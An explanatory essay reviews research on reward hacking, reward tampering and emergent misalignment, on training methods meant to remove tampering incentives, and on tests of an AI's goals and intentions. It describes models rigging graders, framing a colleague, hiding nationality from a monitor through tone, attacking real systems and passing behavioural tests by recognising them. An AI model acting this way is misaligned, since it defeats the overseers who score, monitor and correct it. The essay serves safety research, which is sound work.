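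The models usually learned to cheat, but they didn't consistently become misaligned. In the worst runs with hints in the prompt, the overall misalignment rate was between 4.0% and 6.4%. In the runs where models learned to cheat from planted documents, it was between 5.7% and 12.8%, and one of those models framed a colleague in 65% of trials. But the documents alone had made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, so that part of the effect can't be due to the rewards.

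Jose and Stastny note that this replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation. This is weak evidence against the method, because there was little misalignment to prevent. In discussing their results, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks. The models discovered the hacks themselves, without hints or documents. Both then cheated more often on new tasks, especially coding tasks and tasks with fairly obvious scoring. Scores stayed near zero on the six misalignment tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring test, as it had before training.

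Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to make their models misaligned by adding severe warnings against cheating. The rate of cheating dropped briefly and then recovered, and results on the misalignment tests barely changed. This doesn't match the result from Claude, although introducing a warning partway through training may have less effect than using it from the start. Both models become broadly misaligned when trained on examples of insecure code, so they aren't immune to emergent misalignment.

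Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive to maximize reward. They think planted documents may teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, which it may then associate with a malicious character. Nearly all their environments involved software, and they acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have had a different effect.

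Whether training on one kind of cheating leads to other kinds depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on some exploits and tested them on others. The gpt-oss models cheated more on the new exploits whether or not anyone asked them to. The Qwen models, made by Alibaba, did so only when explicitly asked to cheat, although a training diagram would look the same for both families.

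### More cheating after training on honest answers

The experiments described so far either rewarded cheating or trained models on examples of bad behavior. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) removed every example of cheating from the training data, and their model still cheated more after training.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write a special case for the wrong one, which counted as cheating. A system prompt encouraged this, and the model did it 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, kept only honest ones, and checked many of them by hand. This left 146 examples, each containing the model's reasoning and final code.

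They then trained the model on these examples both with and without the prompt that encouraged cheating. The model cheated less afterward when they kept the prompt, but when they removed it, the model cheated significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind.

This was ordinary training on selected examples, but it amounts to a reward of 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a dishonest one. The training diagram therefore has a path from the model's decision through special-casing to the reward, and special-casing lowers the reward. A developer looking only at the diagram and these rewards would expect less cheating.

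The reasoning in the examples probably explains the increase. Every final answer was honest, but the reasoning mentioned the tests in 50% of the examples and stated an intention to pass them in 32%. Since the prompt had been removed, the model was learning to think this way without being encouraged to.

This could outweigh the effect of the honest answers. Suppose a model cheats 40% of the time when it sets out to pass the tests and 5% of the time otherwise. Without encouragement, it sets out to pass them in 10% of answers, so it cheats 8.5% of the time. If training raises that 10% to the 32% found in the examples and changes nothing else, the cheating rate rises to 16.2%. The honest answers should also make the model less likely to cheat whatever its intention, but they would have to cut both the 40% and 5% rates almost in half to cancel the increase.

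If a model starts out intending to pass the tests in 60% of answers, which gives a cheating rate of 26%, training on the same examples would lower that rate. This fits what happened when Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. GPT-4o cheated more afterward, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. In every model, removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it.

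Statement (b) remains true here in a narrow sense, because no update favored cheating for its effect on the reward. But the experiment violates the assumption that training strengthens a behavior only if it earns more reward than the alternatives. That assumption holds for the simple policy gradient, which trains the model on its answers under the same prompt that produced them. Azarbal and colleagues collected answers under one prompt and trained on them under another, so a behavior that earned no reward could still become more common.

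Alex Turner, who suggested the project, considers the result a success for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A commenter replied that this combines two claims: that training on a successful answer makes the model more likely to repeat the reasoning written in it, and that training strengthens the computation that produced the answer. The first is clearly true, but the second may not be, because the update favors whatever internal change makes the text easiest to produce. The experiment supports the first claim much more than the second, since the reasoning was part of the text the model trained on. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that training on the final code alone would be a valuable test of how much the reasoning mattered.

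They also say their procedure is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. They confirmed the effect only on this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. In the multiple-choice version, it was clear which answers were honest, so overlooked cheating in the training examples is unlikely to explain the result.

### Whether the diagrams were too narrow

A defender of incentive analysis could object that these failures come from drawing the diagram around a single task. A model has one set of weights, which affects its behavior in every environment, so the diagram should cover all of them. For the 2024 experiment, with W for the weights and R for the total training reward, it would look like this:

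```
W → flattery → R
W → checklist → R
W → reward code
```

This diagram is better because it shows that the same weights affect both the rewarded cheating and the reward code. But the reward code still has no path to the training reward, so there is still no instrumental control incentive on it. The diagram does admit an impact incentive, Carey's broader concept, which covers side effects.

The diagram has a tampering path only if the defender merges the checklist and the reward code into one variable, such as "whatever determines the score". The model may well treat them as one. *Physics of RL* notes that its reasoning applies to any pattern of thought that is rewarded in enough of the training, and looking for whatever determines the score is a plausible example. But the diagram doesn't show which variables a model will treat as the same. In the 2024 experiment, the link between flattery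 and tampering became clear only when researchers trained away flattery and saw tampering decline.

The objection is strongest for Hacker-Opus. All 80 of its environments rewarded some kind of cheating, so anyone who had diagrammed them together would have expected the model to look for ways to cheat. The objection also explains why the model wrote notes to a nonexistent reviewer, since a reviewer appeared in other parts of the training.

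A causal incentive diagram doesn't explain the effect of inoculation prompts. The models trained with and without permission to cheat had the same environments and could earn the same rewards, so even a complete diagram would have the same paths to reward for both. Adding obedience as a variable would show that cheating and disobedience go together under the strict prompt, but not how far the disobedience will spread. The synthetic documents are even harder to explain, because they changed what the model learned from reinforcement learning without changing its rewards.

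The objection doesn't explain Azarbal and colleagues' result either. The training and test problems were of the same kind, and the training examples contained no cheating. GPT-4o-mini may have learned to cheat in some exploitable environment at OpenAI, which could explain why it cheated at all, but not why training on honest examples made it cheat more.

Developers sometimes search all of training for a reward that would explain a behavior and don't find one. In several cybersecurity tests, Claude models attacked real systems after being told, wrongly, that they had no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic looked for the origin of this biased reasoning, it found examples in reinforcement learning transcripts, but they did not become more common as training went on. The company concluded that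 its environments probably don't reward the habit directly, and it could not identify a single root cause. A habit that doesn't affect reward can persist through training this way, as the coding agent's 2% tampering rate did when the grader was protected.

Drawing the complete diagram would also be very difficult in practice, because a developer can't include flaws it doesn't know about. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks.

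A complete diagram would also rule out much less. If even one environment in a large training run is exploitable, there is a path from the weights through "whatever determines the score" to the reward, and the developer can no longer use the diagram to claim there is no incentive to tamper.

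## Training methods that remove the incentive, and what remains to be checked

Nobody can list every flaw in a large training run, but a training method can block a whole class of ways to get reward without anyone finding the individual flaws. Researchers have developed at least four such methods. Each supports a claim about updates or optimal policies, but applying that claim to the trained model requires further premises.

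### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Current-reward-function optimization removes the causal path by which an agent's action affects its reward through a later version of its reward function. At each step, a planner scores simulated plans with the current reward function and carries out the first action of the highest-scoring plan. For the coding agent, this means scoring each edit with the grader file as it stood before that edit, so rigging the file doesn't raise the score.

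In the rocks-and-diamonds world, a planner of this kind may push rocks into the goal area and, after a user corrects its reward function, push them out again to make room for diamonds. A planner that foresees such reversals tries to preserve its reward function, while one that ignores them accepts correction. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users change it.

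The planner with foresight could have another reason to influence its reward function if the function carries information about how the world will behave. It might then change the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

The method covers changes to the reward function but not to the information the function receives. A coding agent could leave the original grader alone and feed it a forged test log. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem with its own solutions.

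The evidence is a set of arguments from the diagrams, illustrated in the grid world. The claim assumes agents that actually optimize the stated objective, so it covers optimal policies but leaves open what a network would learn.

### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider a harder case, in which the agent can corrupt every channel that carries feedback. Their method cuts the path from an action through the corrupted channel to the score for that same action:

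1. The policy independently generates two actions, one to carry out and one to ask about.
2. The agent carries out the first.
3. A supervisor rates the other action, taking its long-term consequences into account. The action the agent carried out may corrupt this rating.
4. The algorithm updates the policy using the rating of the action it asked about.

Suppose that a supervisor would rate the coding agent's honest edit 0.7 and its tampering edit 0.2, that rigging the file adds 1 to the recorded rating, and that the agent tampers 2% of the time.

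| Which action the feedback is about | Average recorded rating, tampering edit | Average recorded rating, honest edit | Expected gradient on the tampering logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one the agent carried out | 1.2 | 0.7 | +0.0098 |
| A separately generated one | 0.22 | 0.72 | −0.0098 |

With decoupling, the corruption raises both averages by the same 0.02, so it doesn't affect the comparison. In the general proof for policy gradients, the corruption contributes its average size times the average gradient of the log-probability of the action in question. That average gradient is zero because a policy can only make one action more likely by making others less likely.

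The tampering edit loses here because its code is bad. This supervisor isn't looking for tampering, so, as with a protected grader, training would put no pressure on an edit that fixed the bug and also rigged the file.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than a set amount.

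| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent couldn't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval and optimizing that approval one step at a time, which removes any reason to set up future tampering. Decoupling then cut the tampering rate from 18% to 6%. The penalty backfired because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, tampering without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

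The bottom row may be the most useful for interpreting incentive claims, because that agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks and still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. Adding the detector's penalty to its incorruptible rewards reduced this to 2%.

The results average only two runs per method, and the "supervisor" was a network trained on the true rewards. Human supervisors would find the job harder because they would have to judge actions without ever seeing the results.

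The proof also assumes that corruption raises all ratings equally. Suppose instead that the rigged file adds 1 only to ratings of edits that rig the file. The average recorded rating of a tampering edit is then 0.2 plus the tampering rate. This stays below 0.7 while the agent tampers less than half the time, but if the agent tampers more often than that, training favors tampering. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and suspect that the method can still work if the agent rarely chooses them.

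Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update in the policy-gradient version of their method matches the one uncorrupted approval would give. They also prove that a Q-learning version converges to the policy with the highest approval if it can store a separate estimate for every situation and action. Without a correction for how often it requests feedback on each action, the Q-learning version can converge to tampering, even though the feedback function is the same. The researchers don't claim to know what goals the trained networks have. They say that analyzing the networks too may be desirable, and that whether tampering incentives could survive through generalization is an open question.

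### Rewarding only the effects that bypass a variable

Some variables are both hard to write a reward for and easy to exploit. Farquhar and colleagues call them *delicate*, and give a person's political beliefs as an example. Their path-specific objectives cut the path from the action to the delicate variable, but only inside the calculation of the score. If Z is the delicate variable, the designers choose a default action, estimate what would have happened to Z under it, and use that value to score whatever the agent does:

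```
ordinary score:       utility of action a, with Z as a leaves it
path-specific score:  utility of action a, with Z as the default action would have left it
```

This is easy for the grader file, because the developers can restore the original before scoring. Farquhar and colleagues show that current-reward-function optimization and decoupled approval are special cases of the same idea, each filling in Z differently.

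In the paper's main illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent would have to push them into the river to get through. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person and collects 10. A path-specific agent scores every plan as though the person were still in the way, so the short path appears useless and the agent takes the long one.

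If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short way. It has no reason to push anyone in or pull anyone out. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish not intending to affect a variable from trying not to affect it. An agent that tries to keep a variable constant has a reason to control it. For example, a recommender that tried to keep its users' opinions fixed would have a reason to hide news that might change their minds. A path-specific recommender would have no such reason, but it also wouldn't avoid changing opinions as a side effect.

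An experiment shows how large those side effects can be. Farquhar and colleagues changed the outer loop of Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender so that it compared recommenders as though the articles had not shifted users' interests. Interests then drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. They still drifted because simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift.

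The method also depends on knowing what would have happened to the delicate variable. When effects occur over several steps, designers can't learn this from experiments alone, so they need a trustworthy simulator or a rough rule, such as treating the variable as unchanged.

The proof concerns optimal policies. A policy that is optimal for the path-specific objective is also optimal in a diagram without the arrows into Z, and that diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on Z. Farquhar and colleagues say the resulting agent does not intend to use the delicate variable, but this relies on a definition that equates intending with having an incentive. A trained network fits this description only as far as it behaves like an optimal agent for that objective.

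### One step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for every reward that follows it, so it can reinforce the opening move of a long plan that no human understands. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", cuts the path from an action through later states to later rewards:

```
ordinary training:  reward now + expected sum of later rewards
MONA:               reward now + overseer's approval of the action
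```

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to act with foresight, but the foresight has to come from the overseer's judgment.

The paper compares the two kinds of training in three environments, using the same rewards for both. Two of the environments use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024.

In the first, the model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The overseer checks that the tests are correct but not whether they cover the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all expect the same output, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model had lower measured reward but did better on a hidden set of good tests. The result held across ten runs of each method.

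The test-writing reward counts for a tenth as much as the coding reward. Suppose, for example, that easy and thorough tests are equally correct, and the model's code passes all of the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training gives the easy tests a reward of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and the thorough tests 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. MONA gives both 0.1, so training has no effect on the choice between them and would not steer a model that began by writing easy tests toward thorough ones.

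In the second environment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from the rewritten text. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicts the correct decision, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost no mentions of it. The model had learned to signal nationality through tone. When two applications differed only in nationality, it described the English applicant's finances more negatively than the Welsh applicant's. The MONA model didn't do this, and changing the nationality on an application had no effect on its decisions.

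In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinarily trained model still hid it. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training and that this shaped what it learned.

The third environment is a grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block it, but the fully myopic agent did not.

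The overseer's approval has to reflect whether a plan looks good to the overseer, without using the plan's actual results. In a further loan experiment, a frozen copy of the decision-maker finished each case, and its result was used as the approval. The model again learned to encode nationality, because the frozen copy responded to the tone. Asking better forecasters could also bring the problem back. Traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score without mentioning that anything was wrong.

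MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming environment, the model could still hard-code the expected outputs in its second turn, and it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about an action's prospects. The model may also miss excellent plans whose value the overseer doesn't see. In theory, it can outperform the expert whose approval it is trained on. But the paper advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when the risks were too small to justify the drawbacks.

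The formal result is about incentives, while the experiments test particular trained models. The MONA paper acknowledges this gap, saying that the method "just removes the incentive from RL" and that a model with a character of its own may pursue hacks its training never encouraged. Even perfect optimization does not rule out multi-step hacks, because a step that sets up a later hack may also earn high approval immediately. For example, cleaning up a repository could be good work today and also disable a test that matters next week.

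### Four premises about the finished model

Even if one of these methods works as intended, so that training doesn't reward tampering with the grader file, concluding that the model won't tamper requires at least four more premises. Developers can test all of them to some extent.

| Premise | Possible test |
|---|---|
| The diagram covers every process that selected the model | List every score that affected which weights survived, restore the original grader file, and recompute each score |
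| The starting model rarely tampers | Count tampering before training, on tasks that allow it |
| No rewarded behavior brings tampering along | Count it again during training, including on unfamiliar tasks |
| The learned goal gives no reason to tamper in deployment | Create situations where the model's possible goals recommend different actions |

The list of scores should include benchmarks that the developers used to choose among finished models, and the training data of any reward model they refitted along the way. Recomputing the scores is easy, but it is much harder to know that the list is complete, because in a large company different teams may run the training, filter the data and choose the release.

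The starting rate of tampering matters because removing the reward for tampering creates no pressure against it. Confirming that the rate is low takes many trials. If a model never tampers in n independent trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 3/n. After 300 trials without tampering, the rate could still be 1%, or 10,000 incidents in a million tasks. After 30,000 such trials, the upper bound falls to about 100 incidents.

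Tampering can be a side effect of rewarded behavior, as when an agent knocks over the blocks on its way to an apple. It can also arise through generalization, as when a model that learned to flatter users went on to edit its reward code. Repeatedly counting instances of tampering on the training tasks would detect the side effects. Tampering that arises through generalization is harder to detect because developers have to guess where it will appear.

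Counting how often the finished model tampers gives the most direct evidence available, and it also covers drift from noisy updates. A developer could save effort by relying on this count alone, because if the rate is low, the starting rate and the rewarded behaviors that might have raised it no longer matter. But the count applies only to situations like the ones in the test. Extending it to deployment requires some idea of the model's goals, and many different goals fit the same training rewards.

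Researchers can test for one important goal by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader. The research on causal incentives that produced the path criterion also produced two broader tests.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behavior

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* turns Dennett's intentional stance into a number. The idea is that a policy is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues the goal helps to predict what it does. The *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* of a policy π toward a utility U is

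```
MEG_U(π) = max over π' in M_U of  E_π[ sum over decisions D of
               ( log π'(D | what the agent observes) − log(1 / n_D) ) ]
```

Here n_D is the number of options at decision D, and M_U is a set of model policies that contains, for each achievable expected utility, the most random policy that achieves it. Using the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond how well it does. The formula finds the model policy that best predicts the agent's actual choices and compares its accuracy with that of random guessing.

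For a single decision, the model policies choose each option d with probability proportional to exp(β · E[U | d]). At β = 0 the choice is random, and a larger β makes the policy pursue U more reliably. Suppose a mouse can go toward a piece of cheese or away from it, and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model policy does the same, so its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness toward the cheese is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0.69 if the mouse always went toward the cheese, and 0 if it moved at random.

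Take the coding agent that wants a green test report. During training, the grader file is read-only and the agent can fix every bug, so its only options are to fix the bug or give up. It always fixes the bug. After release, the file is writable and half the bugs are too hard for the agent. On those bugs, it can leave its best honest attempt, which produces a red report, or rig the file, which leaves worse code but produces a green report. It always rigs the file. Let the utility for good code be 1 if the agent leaves the better of the two possible versions of the code and 0 otherwise.

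| Tasks in the measurement | Goal-directedness toward good code | Goal-directedness toward a green report |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tasks after release | 0 | 0.69 |

Both goals predict the agent's behavior perfectly on the training tasks, so the measure can't distinguish them there. It can distinguish them after release because the agent then leaves the better code only half the time, which is no better than chance. A developer would have to test the agent on tasks like those it gets after release to learn anything about which goal it has.

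The paper itself notes that the measure describes behavior only in the situations where it was taken, and that a spurious goal may predict behavior there as well as the real one. The score is also always zero for a goal the agent cannot affect. If the grader file is read-only, an agent that would rig it given the chance still scores zero for the goal of rigging it.

The score also depends on which variables are chosen. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions if the utility function can be complicated enough, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would reveal very little. Leaving out the variable a model pursues can make the score misleadingly low. The measure also has trouble separating ends from means. The paper proves that if a decision affects an outcome only through some intermediate variables, and nothing else connects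 the two, the agent appears at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate variables as toward the outcome. An agent that pursues a green report for its own sake could therefore look just like one that pursues it in order to stay in use.

The measure behaved sensibly in experiments with policies in a 40-square grid world. Measured goal-directedness fell as the policies became more random. It also fell as the task became easier, because doing well on an easy task is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing a goal. The calculation requires running other policies in the same environment, and nobody knows yet whether it is practical for large models.

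Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that no such measure can be objective, partly because goals can be specified more and more finely. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and their behavior in most matches won't reveal which. They conclude that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system.

That seems right, although it is less of a problem for a developer who already has a particular file in mind. It becomes serious when the danger lies in the finer version. "Get a green report" and "get a green report unless somebody would notice the rigging" lead to the same action whenever nobody is watching, but to different actions in the supervised tests that developers are most likely to run.

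Low scores can also come from a lack of skill, since an agent that tries to rig a file but keeps failing may look as if it has no goal. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 proposal by Everitt and colleagues to measure an agent's abilities first and then compare its behavior with the best those abilities allow.

### Testing what an agent intends

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for the reasons behind an action. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce that outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. But he would still start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, so he doesn't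 intend to destroy the car.

This definition depends on what the agent believes and wants, which is hard to observe in a network. The behavioral version of the test therefore looks for a change in what the agent does:

1. Observe the agent's behavior and the outcome it causes.
2. Guarantee that outcome whatever the agent does.
3. Check whether the agent now behaves differently. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason.

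(The full definition also covers agents with several reasons, and requires the smallest set of guaranteed outcomes that changes the behavior. Ward and colleagues concede that checking every such set is infeasible in practice.)

The test was applied to the CoinRun agent that had learned to run right. When the coin was directly in front of it, the agent kept running to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behavior. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course.

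They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, subject to allergies. By this test, it gave the original answer in order to get an ambulance to the user. In another conversation, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept going when the user said "apple" instead.

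Another example shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". The added sentence most likely alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating. Applied naively, though, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make explosives. With language models, guaranteeing an outcome usually means adding words to a prompt, and those words can also affect the model's behavior in other ways.

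If a coding agent has rigged its grader file, a developer could make the report green whatever the agent does, and make this clear to the agent. If the agent then stops touching the file, it was probably rigging it to get a green report. If it continues, the result is ambiguous. Rigging the file may be a habit or serve some other purpose, but an agent whose only goal is a green report could also continue, because it gets one either way.

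Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioral test agrees with their definition of intention under two assumptions. The agent must respond optimally to every change in its environment, and it must prefer one policy to another only when that policy earns strictly more. The second assumption rules out any preference between policies that earn the same, but a network trained by gradient descent needn't satisfy it. Ward and colleagues think GPT-4 adapts well enough for the result to hold approximately, but a handful of conversations can't establish this.

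The test can also only explain tampering that has occurred, so it can't clear a model that has never tampered. Goal-directedness measurements similarly miss goals that a model has had no chance to act on. Both methods rely only on behavior, so a model that recognizes a test and behaves well during it can pass either one.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that understanding the algorithm inside a network might reveal its goals in a way that generalizes to new situations, though in 2024 it described behavioral methods as more practical. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining a network's internals avoids their objection. They discuss training a classifier to recognize goal-directedness from a network's internal activity, which still requires its designers to decide how to distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific one.
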